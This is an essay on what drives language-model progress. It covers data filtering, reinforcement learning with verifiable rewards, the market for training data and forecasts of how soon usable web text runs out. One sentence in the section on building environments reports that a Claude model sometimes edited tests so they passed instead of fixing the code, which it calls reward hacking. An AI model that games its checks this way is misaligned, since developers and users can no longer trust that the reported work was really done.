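Researchers had already run half of this test by keeping the recipe fixed and changing the data. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a competition in which entrants chose what to keep from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, then used standard recipes to train models of between 412 million and 7 billion parameters. The organisers scored the models on 53 tests. *DataComp-LM* reports that using a trained model to select good pages was the key to a good dataset.

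The organisers' own dataset kept only about 3 trillion tokens, just over 1 per cent of the pool, according to *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025). Li and colleagues compared a model trained on this dataset with MAP-Neo, previously the best model with openly available data. Their model scored six percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, with half the compute. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of the data less well than those within the competition. Gundlach and colleagues report a claimed tenfold gain in efficiency for the new dataset, but add that most of the older web datasets in the study were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency.

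Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb in a similar way. They trained more than 70 models, changing only how they prepared the text. Most of the filtering tests used models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 28 billion tokens. One of the most effective older filters deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark, which removed about 30 per cent of the text. FineWeb-Edu, their selection of the most educational text, is less than a tenth of the size of FineWeb, but models trained on it did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

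Removing more text did not always help. When Penedo and colleagues deleted duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, only 4 trillion tokens remained and the models hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, they found that the tenth of the text they had kept was worse than the nine tenths they had deleted. It contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. A plausible reason is that good pages stay online and turn up again in later snapshots, so they look like duplicates, while junk tends to appear only once.

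These models were small, but some evidence comes from larger ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Averaged over ten tests, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 53.2, the one trained on the *DataComp-LM* dataset 57.0, and the one trained on Nvidia's own high-quality selection 60.1. All three datasets come from Common Crawl, and all three runs used about the same compute. The spread of about seven points is larger than the gain from the architecture change that *Physics of Language Models* was written to test.

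Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, for the Dwarkesh Podcast, came closest to running Millidge's full test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of much the same text that GPT-2 was trained on. The newest was OLMo 2's recipe and UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web dataset. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At their largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

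The extra data in the newer collections can hardly explain this gain. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual reading of the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that. The gain must have come mostly from which text the models were trained on. The Pile, a bigger and more varied collection from the intervening years, did worse than OpenWebText on these tests.

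Patel and Han measured a joint improvement from the two of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Whichever improvement comes last therefore adds much less than it would alone, as with the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

Patel and Han also caution against applying their result to frontier models. Their models were tiny, and a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. A large one may do better with more text of lower average quality, particularly if strict filtering would force it to train on the same pages dozens of times. They think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment at a fixed small budget cannot measure. The Nvidia runs used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest and still showed a clear difference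 between datasets, so the effect doesn't vanish quickly with scale, though even these runs were far smaller than a frontier run.

Even taken at face value, the gain from data is modest compared with the growth of compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so it grows 12-fold in about 18 months. By this measure, six years of better web datasets produced about the same gain as 18 months of buying more chips and running them for longer. This supports the compute view for pretraining, but it doesn't refute Millidge, because he also counts material that experts and models produce on purpose, which Patel and Han left out.

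### What follows for the growth of the web

Both sides of this dispute can explain most of the progress without the web growing. On the compute view, laboratories trained on more of the existing text. On Millidge's view, they trained on better text, and they got the better web text mostly by selecting it more carefully. Patel and Han note that most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same Common Crawl. The newer selections include some newer pages, so the web's growth may have contributed something. But the experiments show that, with the same compute and no newly written text, a laboratory can get a more capable model by changing its filters.

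Filtering can't keep producing such gains indefinitely, because the supply of good pages is finite and each improvement leaves fewer bad ones to remove. It also reduces the amount of text available, while growth in compute lets laboratories train on more. The 3 trillion tokens left after filtering in *DataComp-LM* are only a fifth of what Llama 3 trained on in 2024. A laboratory with much more compute has to relax its filters, reuse the same text or find text elsewhere, and new pages could then start to matter.

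## The view that progress now depends on data made to teach chosen skills

On the third view, models now improve mainly through training material made to teach chosen skills. A laboratory that runs short of good web pages can pay people to make this material. A web page is usually written for some other purpose, and a model learns whatever the page happens to contain. In targeted training, the developer starts with a skill the model lacks and produces tasks, demonstrations or environments that teach it. An environment is a simulated workplace, program or set of tasks in which a model can act and receive a score.

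### Two ways to learn to repair a program

Suppose a developer wants a model that can fix faulty programs. One such program calculates each customer's average order value and crashes when a customer has no orders, because it divides by zero.

Language models learn to debug code partly from forum posts on the web. For example, someone posts broken code with its error message, and another user replies that the program should first check for an empty list. During pretraining, a model predicts this conversation one token at a time. It predicts the reply better if its parameters link the error message to empty lists, so it picks up some knowledge of debugging. After many thousands of such threads, it has learned many common faults and their usual fixes.

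However, the posts leave out most of the work. The stranger may have tried two other ideas first without mentioning them. Often nobody reports whether the fix worked, and pretraining rewards the model as much for predicting a wrong answer as a right one. A thread also rarely includes the rest of the program, so the model gets little practice at finding one bad line among hundreds of files.

For targeted training, the developer takes a repository (a project's collection of code files) and adds tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result. One test enters a customer with no orders and fails until someone repairs the fault. The model can open files, change them and run the code, and it receives a reward if every test passes at the end. It practises the search that the forum posts left out and gets clear feedback on whether its repair worked. But it learns only what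 the tests measure. If they don't check that the code is readable, the training doesn't reward the model for making it readable.

### How a reward changes the model

The repository exercise is an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, describe its standard form. The developer has a set of questions with known answers. The model produces an output o, and a fixed program called a verifier, V, compares it with the known answer a:

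reward = V(o, a)

The reward is typically 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward. In the repository, the tests take the place of the known answer.

Dylan Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this works in GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. The model attempts the same task several times, sometimes hundreds of times. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. The verifier scores them all, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. In its simplest form, the comparison is

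advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group

If two of eight attempts repair the program, the average reward is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of +0.75, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The training program then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. Over many tasks, the model becomes more likely to do whatever tended to precede success, such as reproducing a crash before changing any code, without anyone having to write that habit down. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

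If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Useful tasks are therefore ones the model solves only some of the time, and the right difficulty rises as the model improves.

For example, Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of Qwen3's reinforcement learning, according to Patel and AJ. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but the developers wanted questions that the model had not already trained on, covered many subfields and were as hard as the model could manage. Finding such questions takes a lot of filtering and many trial runs. A later stage covered more than 20 domains, but Alibaba did not say how many examples it used.

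RLVR therefore needs few examples but a lot of compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, regards reinforcement learning as a way to make synthetic data: a laboratory uses compute to find the right text, then trains on it. On this account, the third view is partly a version of the compute view, because a laboratory with excellent tasks but few chips could not run enough attempts to benefit from the tasks.

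### Who makes the tasks

Patel and AJ report that laboratories recruit people with doctorates in science and engineering to write questions hard enough for current models. These experts also write rubrics, lists of what a good answer should contain, which are useful where no program can check the result. For example, a doctor can specify that advice about chest pain must mention calling an ambulance, and a second model can then grade answers against the list. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Patel and AJ argue that developers can train any skill they can measure this way. But a model's grade is a weaker check than a test run by a program, because the grading model may misread the answer or the rubric may omit something important.

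Building an environment is mostly software engineering. For the repair task, someone has to package the repository so that it runs reliably through thousands of attempts, responds quickly and recovers from crashes. They also have to prevent cheating. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests to make them pass instead of repairing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a badly built environment can teach the wrong skill this way. Longer tasks cost more, since a model may have to work for hours before it receives a reward.

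According to Epoch AI, a growing number of start-ups specialise in this work, in fields including software engineering, computer use, mathematics and finance. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing have also entered the business. Builders don't always know how customers use their environments. One founder could not say how much customers used them for reinforcement learning and how much they used them to collect one model's solutions for another to imitate. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much any one kind of targeted data contributes.

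Laboratories behave as though the data were valuable. After the supplier Scale AI allied itself with Meta, rival laboratories moved much of their business to other suppliers. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and AJ's work, says they did so to keep Meta from seeing the data they wanted most.

Experts can also supply work they have already done. OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors to upload real files from past and current jobs, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories, according to a Wired report relayed by the Greek news site Liberal.gr. OpenAI told them to remove confidential and personal information first. An intellectual property lawyer warned that this was very risky for an AI lab, because it had to trust the contractors to judge what was confidential. Like web text, these files were made for purposes other than training AI, but most would never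 have appeared online.

### Depue's case for buying data

Will Depue's essay *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026) makes the fullest argument for this view. The title refers to OpenAI's huge data-centre project, and Depue asks what an equally ambitious effort to collect data would look like. He thinks laboratories have nearly used up the data that had already accumulated on the internet, and that good new pages appear too slowly to replace it.

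Depue's main concern is that a great deal of knowledge never reaches the web, a problem that more web pages would not solve. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to explain it fully. An experienced accountant, for example, may sense that a set of figures is wrong before knowing why. Other knowledge sits in company records or in procedures that nobody has written down. Depue observes that where AI systems do badly, the web almost always covers the subject poorly or the data is private, expensive or not digitised. He believes that with equivalent training data, AI systems would be as good at accounting, and at many legal and medical tasks, as they are at programming.

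His comparison with programming is suggestive, but programming has another advantage besides plentiful data. A computer can run code and check the result within seconds, whereas a legal argument may not get a real test until a judge hears the case. If models were still worse at law than at programming after training on huge numbers of private legal documents, that would suggest that the lack of quick, reliable checks mattered more than the lack of text.

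Depue also expects each additional dataset to become more valuable as models improve, because a system that can do a whole job is worth far more than one that can do most of it. Suppose a job has 100 steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the job only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it finishes 90 per cent of the time. A laboratory might therefore pay a lot for data about a rare problem that causes most of the remaining failures. The argument is weaker for jobs in which a person can easily catch and correct mistakes.

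Depue estimates current spending across data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding what laboratories spend on their own data work. He forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030, a 14-fold increase that would require spending to almost double every year for four years. He gives no source for the $7 billion, though he mentions a rumour that Mercor alone has revenue of $2 billion, which would be more than a quarter of the total. Dwarkesh Patel also describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year and could reach $100 billion, but this is similar commentary, not an independent count. It seems safe to say that laboratories spend billions on such data, but the total and the forecast are very uncertain.

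The forecast depends on Depue's expectation that laboratories will come to invest as heavily in data as in compute because the two are equally important. But importance doesn't determine price. OpenAI paid very little for the web text that was essential to GPT-3. Rising expenditure could mean that bought data is improving models quickly, or that each improvement now costs more because the cheap data is gone. Spending totals can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure how much capability a laboratory gains from each extra million dollars of data.

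Depue has worked as a researcher at OpenAI, which buys this kind of data. He argues in the essay that data companies are a good bet for as long as AI systems still need data, but does not disclose whether he has invested in any. These are reasons to want better evidence for his figures, though they don't show that he is wrong.

A reader who commented on the essay objected that companies with valuable private data have little reason to give it to a laboratory that may then sell the same expertise to their competitors, and that they can demand more for the data as it becomes scarcer. The reader would prefer models that learn on the job while the data stays with its owner.

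Depue expects the pace of data collection to directly limit how fast AI automates the economy. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that a new type of AI system would start without examples to learn from, and that making them would slow progress. But it argues that the delay would be roughly the same for each new type, so each step could still be faster than the last, though slower than it would be without the delay. It adds that AI systems can produce millions of the examples themselves. That is plausible for AI research, much of which a computer can run and score, but less so for an accountant's tacit knowledge, which a model can hardly generate if nobody has recorded it.

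### Learning from experience instead of experts

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) agree with Depue that human text is running out as a source of progress, but they want to replace it with AI systems' own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They expect AI systems to learn mainly from their own actions and the consequences, and this experience to become far larger than the stock of human data.

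Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks every step of a proof. As the system improved, it could prove harder statements, which in turn improved its training data. Silver and Sutton think a fixed method of producing synthetic data could not keep pace with a system's improvement in this way.

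Depue wants to collect what experts already know, but Silver and Sutton argue that a system that learns from experts' approval can't discover a strategy the experts undervalue. If a chef judges cake recipes by reading them, the system learns to write recipes that chefs approve of. But it can learn that a strange recipe works if people bake the cake and say whether they liked it. Silver and Sutton call this second kind of reward grounded because it comes from the actual result rather than a prediction of it.

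This matters most for discovering new knowledge. For a routine tax return, an expert's judgement is probably good enough, and it is much faster than waiting to see whether the tax authority objects. Many grounded rewards are slow or hard to interpret. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn to give health advice from a person's heart rate and sleep, but those may change for many reasons unrelated to the advice. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded in games and simulations but not on open-ended problems in the real world. AlphaProof had a perfect checker, which most jobs lack.

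The two approaches can work together. In the repository exercise, an expert chooses the fault and writes the tests, and the model finds its own repair. Because the tests define success, the expert does not have to judge each attempt or demonstrate the method. Silver and Sutton themselves expect that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning.

Their claim that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" dates from April 2025 and may no longer hold. The loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen faster since February 2026, although the figures don't show whether human text caused this. Silver also has a commercial interest in the argument. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about the chapter, he left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round.

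### How targeted training still uses the web

Web text and targeted data overlap more than Depue's essay might suggest. Depue notes that many of the mathematics and coding tasks for reinforcement learning were available online. For example, a public repository where someone fixed a bug and added a test already contains most of what is needed for an exercise in fixing that bug. As programmers publish more repositories, AI developers get more potential tasks, so the growth of the web can help targeted training too. The gain depends on how many of the new tasks are hard enough to teach a current model anything, and Depue thinks hard ones are running out.

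In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong and colleagues made a model reason in writing before it predicted the next token, and rewarded it if the prediction matched the real text. Any passage can supply tasks this way, because the next token is the known answer. On the hardest tokens in their test, the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 20.4 to 23.8 per cent.

This result is modest evidence for using the method on the whole web. The training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, taken from a dataset collected from websites, and the test problems came from the same dataset. The model had also already learned to reason from a stronger model's output.

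Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, tried a related method on more ordinary material, including academic papers, textbooks and question-and-answer pairs from Common Crawl. They rewarded a piece of reasoning according to how much it helped the model predict the next token:

reward = log p(next token, with reasoning) − log p(next token, without reasoning)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 20 to 40 per cent, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, and if it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The model therefore gets partial credit for useful reasoning even when it would still have predicted the wrong token.

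Hatamizadeh and colleagues started from a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary pretraining on the extra text barely changed its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests, from 30.3 to 30.9. Training with the new reward on the same text raised it to 36.0. After identical further training, the two versions scored 39.9 and 42.5, so about half of the advantage remained. The new method uses much more compute per token, but they report that it still performed better when they gave ordinary pretraining 35 times as much data to match the compute.

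If such methods work for frontier models, those models could learn more from old web pages than they did the first time, even if the web stopped growing. But Dong and colleagues had their model write eight chains of reasoning for every token they trained it to predict. If a laboratory generated that much text per token, it would run out of compute long before it got through the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

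## How fast usable online text is growing

How soon AI labs run short of good human-written text online depends on how much of it there is, how fast it grows, and how fast training sets grow. Many of the figures people cite come from a 2024 model by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, whose forecast depends little on how fast the web grows.

### Two ways to count the text online

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in. Google reports roughly how many pages match a search, and one can estimate the index's size from that count. For example, if a word appears on 1 per cent of the pages in a large reference collection, and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, then the index holds about 250 billion pages, assuming the word is equally common in both.

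Villalobos and colleagues did this for 100 words, ranging from common to rare. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Google's counts are unreliable too, since its interface for programmers gives numbers about twice as high as its ordinary search page does for the same words.

To get from pages to tokens, they multiplied:

tokens on the indexed web = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

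The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so multiplying the tokens per page by the estimated number of pages gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median is a little higher, 510 trillion, because it comes from a simulation that drew each number from a range of plausible values. The interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, a factor of 16, mostly because the number of pages is uncertain.

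Their second estimate starts from the user statistics that big platforms report. Facebook's 3 billion users, for example, write about 10 trillion tokens of posts and comments a year. They scaled up from such platforms, using each one's share of web traffic, to get the estimate of 180 to 500 trillion tokens uploaded in 2024. They then assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, calculated each year's uploads from the number of users, and added up all the years. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion.

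Villalobos and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, and they doubt that laboratories could use much of the text on closed platforms and in private messages. Training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, and the text is probably worse than ordinary web text and is split among rival companies. They estimate that even getting all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

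### From raw text to usable text

If 20 per cent of the indexed web's text is good enough to train on, about 100 trillion tokens remain. Laboratories can also train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues count this as multiplying the stock by two to five, which gives an effective stock of roughly 200 to 500 trillion tokens. The estimate in their summary is about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, but a chart in the paper itself shows closer to 400 trillion.

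In 2022, an earlier version of the same forecasting model predicted that laboratories would use up high-quality text by 2024. The 2024 version moved the date to 2028, mostly because of two findings by other researchers. The first, that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than books and scientific papers do, raised the estimate of good text fivefold. The second, that models can learn from several passes through the same text, raised it by another factor of two to five.

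Together, these findings increased the estimated supply 10- to 25-fold in two years. Even at the highest growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues consider plausible, the web itself would have grown by only about 21 per cent over the same period. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from learning how to use existing text.

### Why the growth rate is uncertain

An earlier study using the same method found that the size of Google's index fluctuated between 2006 and 2015 but showed no upward trend. Villalobos and colleagues offer several explanations for why it didn't grow even though people constantly publish new pages. One is link rot, in which links stop working because owners delete pages or reorganise their sites. Estimates range from 2 to 16 per cent of links a year, so lost pages could offset new ones. Google may also keep its index at a size it can afford, dropping weak pages as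 better ones appear. Or the method may miss growth outside the West, where most new internet users live.

Other indicators do show growth, at very different rates. Global internet traffic grew by 24 per cent in 2016, but most traffic comes from people watching and reading, so this is at best an upper limit on the growth of writing. The number of Wikipedia pages grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and the number of internet users by 2 to 4 per cent. The average page in Common Crawl has also grown longer by 2 to 4 per cent a year, so the amount of text could rise even if the number of pages did not.

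Villalobos and colleagues capped their range of growth rates at 10 per cent because faster growth would require the average user to create many more pages each year, but the number of tweets per user, for example, has stayed roughly constant.

Link rot matters less to a laboratory than to a reader, because the laboratory can still train on a saved copy of a page after its owner takes the page down. If a laboratory keeps old crawls and adds all the new pages each year, its stock could grow by nearly 10 per cent a year even if the live web stayed the same size.

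Later work has not narrowed the range much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives growth rates of 3 per cent a year for web data and fourfold a year for pretraining compute, but it cites Epoch AI's work for both, so these are not independent measurements.

The size of Common Crawl is also a poor measure of how fast usable online text is growing, because it depends on what the crawler collects. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot every month or two. If the snapshots stay about the same size and contain a similar amount of new text, the archive grows by a constant amount each year, and its percentage growth falls. For example, adding 5 trillion tokens is 5 per cent growth for an archive of 100 trillion and 2.5 per cent for one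 of 200 trillion.

Internet users are easier to count. The latest figure from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), is 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, up about 3 per cent from 6.1 billion in 2025. A year earlier, ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) reported more than 240 million new users, a rise of about 4 per cent. The difference between the two growth rates means little, since ITU has since revised its 2025 total upwards by 100 million.

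The long-term slowdown is much clearer. ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026) puts the number of internet users in 2005 at just over a billion, which means it has grown by an average of about 9 per cent a year since then. Growth can't return to that rate for long, because only about 2 billion people are still offline. If they all came online tomorrow and wrote as much as current users, the yearly flow of text would increase by about a third.

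### The race between training sets and the web

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If both trends continue, the time until a training set is as large as the effective stock is

years = ln(S / D) / ln(d / s)

S is the stock, D is the size of the training set, and d and s are the factors by which the training set and the stock grow each year. With a stock of 300 trillion tokens that grows by 3 per cent a year, this is ln(300/10) / ln(2.4/1.03), or 4.0 years. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

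| Stock in 2024 | Yearly growth of the stock | Yearly growth of training sets | Years until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | none | 2.4-fold | 3.9 |
| 300 trillion | 3% | 2.4-fold | 4.0 |
| 300 trillion | 10% | 2.4-fold | 4.4 |
| 300 trillion | 20% | 2.4-fold | 4.9 |
| 100 trillion | none | 2.4-fold | 2.6 |
| 1,000 trillion | none | 2.4-fold | 5.3 |
| 300 trillion | none | 1.86-fold | 5.5 |
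| 300 trillion | none | 3.0-fold | 3.1 |

Growth of 20 per cent a year, twice the top of the plausible range, delays the meeting point by only one year. The size of the stock and the growth of training sets affect the date more. The last two rows use the ends of the 95 per cent interval that Villalobos and colleagues give for the growth of training sets, and their meeting points are more than two years apart.

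The web's growth matters little here because training sets are growing so much faster. In the fourth year, the training set would have to grow by nearly 200 trillion tokens to stay on trend, while a stock of 300 trillion tokens growing by 3 per cent a year would gain only about 10 trillion.

As long as laboratories have plenty of unused text, faster growth of the web would barely change how much they can train on. Once they have used it all, a laboratory that had been adding 140 per cent to its training set each year could add only about 3 per cent a year from new web text.

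Villalobos and colleagues' own forecast is more careful than this calculation, because training sets may not stay on their past trend. They averaged that trend with a second projection based on computing power. If a laboratory uses 20 tokens for each parameter, as the Chinchilla work suggests, then N = D/20, and the rule C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C / 6)

By this formula, a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations needs about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expect a run of that size in 2028. That is also their median estimate for when training runs will use the full stock of text, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032.

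Laboratories use up the stock of text sooner if they train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends. They often do this because smaller models are cheaper to run for customers. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that laboratories would use the whole stock by 2027 at five times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, and by 2025 at 100 times. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained at ten times the recommended ratio.

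These dates also depend on a laboratory being able to obtain the whole indexed web. Common Crawl has only about a quarter as much text, 130 trillion tokens before filtering. By the same arithmetic, a laboratory that relied on it alone would run short after about 2.3 years, in 2026. It could postpone this by running its own crawler.

A laboratory could in principle pay people to write more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens. That is about six times what the indexed web gains in a year at 3 per cent growth. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages, and they think paying writers makes sense only for small amounts of specialised text.

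### Training sets since 2024

If training sets grew on trend from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The largest sets that developers disclosed in 2025 were above this trend. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Meta reported more than 30 trillion for its Llama 4 models. Qwen3's training set was 2.4 times the size of Llama 3's, which had 15 trillion tokens a year earlier. If training sets kept growing at that rate from Qwen3's size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027.

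However, these totals are not all web text. Meta's total includes images and video, while Alibaba's covers 119 languages and includes material generated by other models. The totals show that training sets kept growing at about the expected rate, but also that developers had begun to fill them from sources other than human writing on the web. Olmo 3 used only about 6 trillion tokens in pretraining, so a capable model doesn't need the largest possible training set.

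Less evidence is available for 2026, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally keep the size of their training sets secret. Those training sets may now be smaller than the trend predicts. A lab that shifts compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning needs less new text, so the stock of usable text lasts longer.

### How much of the new text people write

Language models write a growing share of new text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. By comparison, the indexed web gains about 15 trillion tokens a year at 3 per cent growth. Most of what chatbots write stays in private conversations, but even a small part of it would add a lot of text to the web.

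*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurement so far, estimating that by August 2026 about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. Before 2022 the share was close to zero. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the first from January 2019, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They ran all of the pages through Open Pangram, a small language model trained to tell AI writing from human writing. They also ran the English pages through Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to language models. They did not use Binoculars on pages in other languages because it caught only 15 per cent of the AI-written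 text in a test on non-English text.

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, and both distort the result. If p is the true share of pages with AI text, then

share flagged = p × (share of AI pages caught) + (1 − p) × (share of human pages wrongly flagged)

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If it flags 25 per cent of a sample, the true AI share is (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 24 per cent. If it flags 6 per cent, the true share is only about 1 per cent, so false alarms matter most when AI text is rare.

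Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They treated flags on pages from before 2022 as mostly false alarms, since hardly any AI text was online then, and used labelled test sets to measure how much AI text each detector missed. They also let the rate of false alarms vary with the language, length and type of page. This makes their estimate more reliable than a simple count of flagged pages, though newer models may write in ways the test sets don't cover.

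Other studies give higher numbers, mainly because they measure different things. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch show significant signs of AI authorship. That figure covers only new pages, whereas Visokay and colleagues measured all the pages in a crawl, old and new. Pew also looked only at pages in English, where AI text is more common, and did not correct for the detector's mistakes. The Portuguese business newspaper ECO reports a study by the firm Graphite in which AI-written articles outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024. Graphite counts new English-language articles, and Visokay and colleagues note that its figure stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even when the AI-written share of new articles is constant, the AI-written share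 of the whole web still rises as new articles accumulate.

It is quite possible that the web is still growing while the part that people write without AI is not. In the year to August 2026, the share of crawlable pages without AI text fell from about 84 to 76 per cent. To keep the number of such pages constant, the total number of pages would have had to grow by more than 10 per cent. If the total grew by only 3 per cent, the number of pages without AI text fell by about 7 per cent. This calculation is rough, because a crawl is a sample of the web and some of the AI-edited pages are largely human work.

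AI text is less common on well-linked websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the top group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5 per cent in the bottom group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It was also rarer on government and university sites than on commercial ones. A laboratory can therefore avoid some AI text by favouring well-linked sites, but that would also exclude small sites, such as a local plumber's or rabbit breeder's, with information that no institution has published.

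### Training on the output of other models

Whether AI-written pages harm future models depends on how labs use them. The best-known warning comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained a series of language models, each on text the previous one had generated. Rare material disappeared from the output first, and later models produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, a decline researchers call model collapse.

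Sampling explains part of it. Suppose one token in a million in human text is the name of a particular beetle, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If it then generates a million tokens, there is a 37 per cent chance that the name won't appear. If it doesn't, a second model trained only on those tokens can't learn the name, and neither can a third trained only on the second's output. Each generation loses more rare words and facts in this way.

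Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this experiment discards the human text, which a laboratory has no reason to do. Their models also got worse when they replaced the training data with model output in each generation, but did not collapse when they added the output to the original human data. The beetle's name would then stay in the training set no matter how often the models omitted it.

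The second set-up is much closer to what laboratories do, since they still have the text that people wrote before 2022. Collapse therefore seems unlikely for a careful laboratory, and a smaller loss is more plausible. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which repeated training on model-written text had diminishing or even negative returns, and others in which models gained less from additional data. If models learn little from AI-written pages that they couldn't learn from older text, the useful part of the web grows more slowly than the web as a whole.

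The effect may be different when developers deliberately produce synthetic text and check it, as they can in mathematics or programming. Nobody checks most AI-written web pages this way. A laboratory can try to filter them out, but its detectors will also remove some good human-written pages by mistake.

### Closed sites and old books

Website owners have also begun to block AI laboratories from collecting their text. Most use a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that crawlers should not visit, though a crawler can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, checked these files for the sites in C4, a widely used collection of web text from Common Crawl. Within about a year, owners had fully closed off sites that held about 5 per cent of C4's tokens, and 28 per cent of the tokens from its most actively maintained and important sources. These sources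 are the most likely to publish good new text, so blocking affects the supply of new text more than the stock of existing text. Copies that laboratories made earlier still exist, although website owners may dispute the right to use them.

More recently, site owners and publishers have gained finer control over who uses their text and how. Lorica describes tools that let a site set different rules for search engine crawlers, AI training crawlers and AI agents. One system, still in closed testing, lets a site quote crawlers a price for access. An academic publisher has allowed AI research products to look up passages in selected books, but not to train on them. As such arrangements spread, new text can be easy to read online but unavailable for training.

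Losing half of the effective stock would bring the meeting point forward by about ten months, according to the formula. If the remaining stock grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take 23 years to make up the loss. Decisions about access can therefore easily matter more than the web's growth, whether they reduce the usable stock or add to it.

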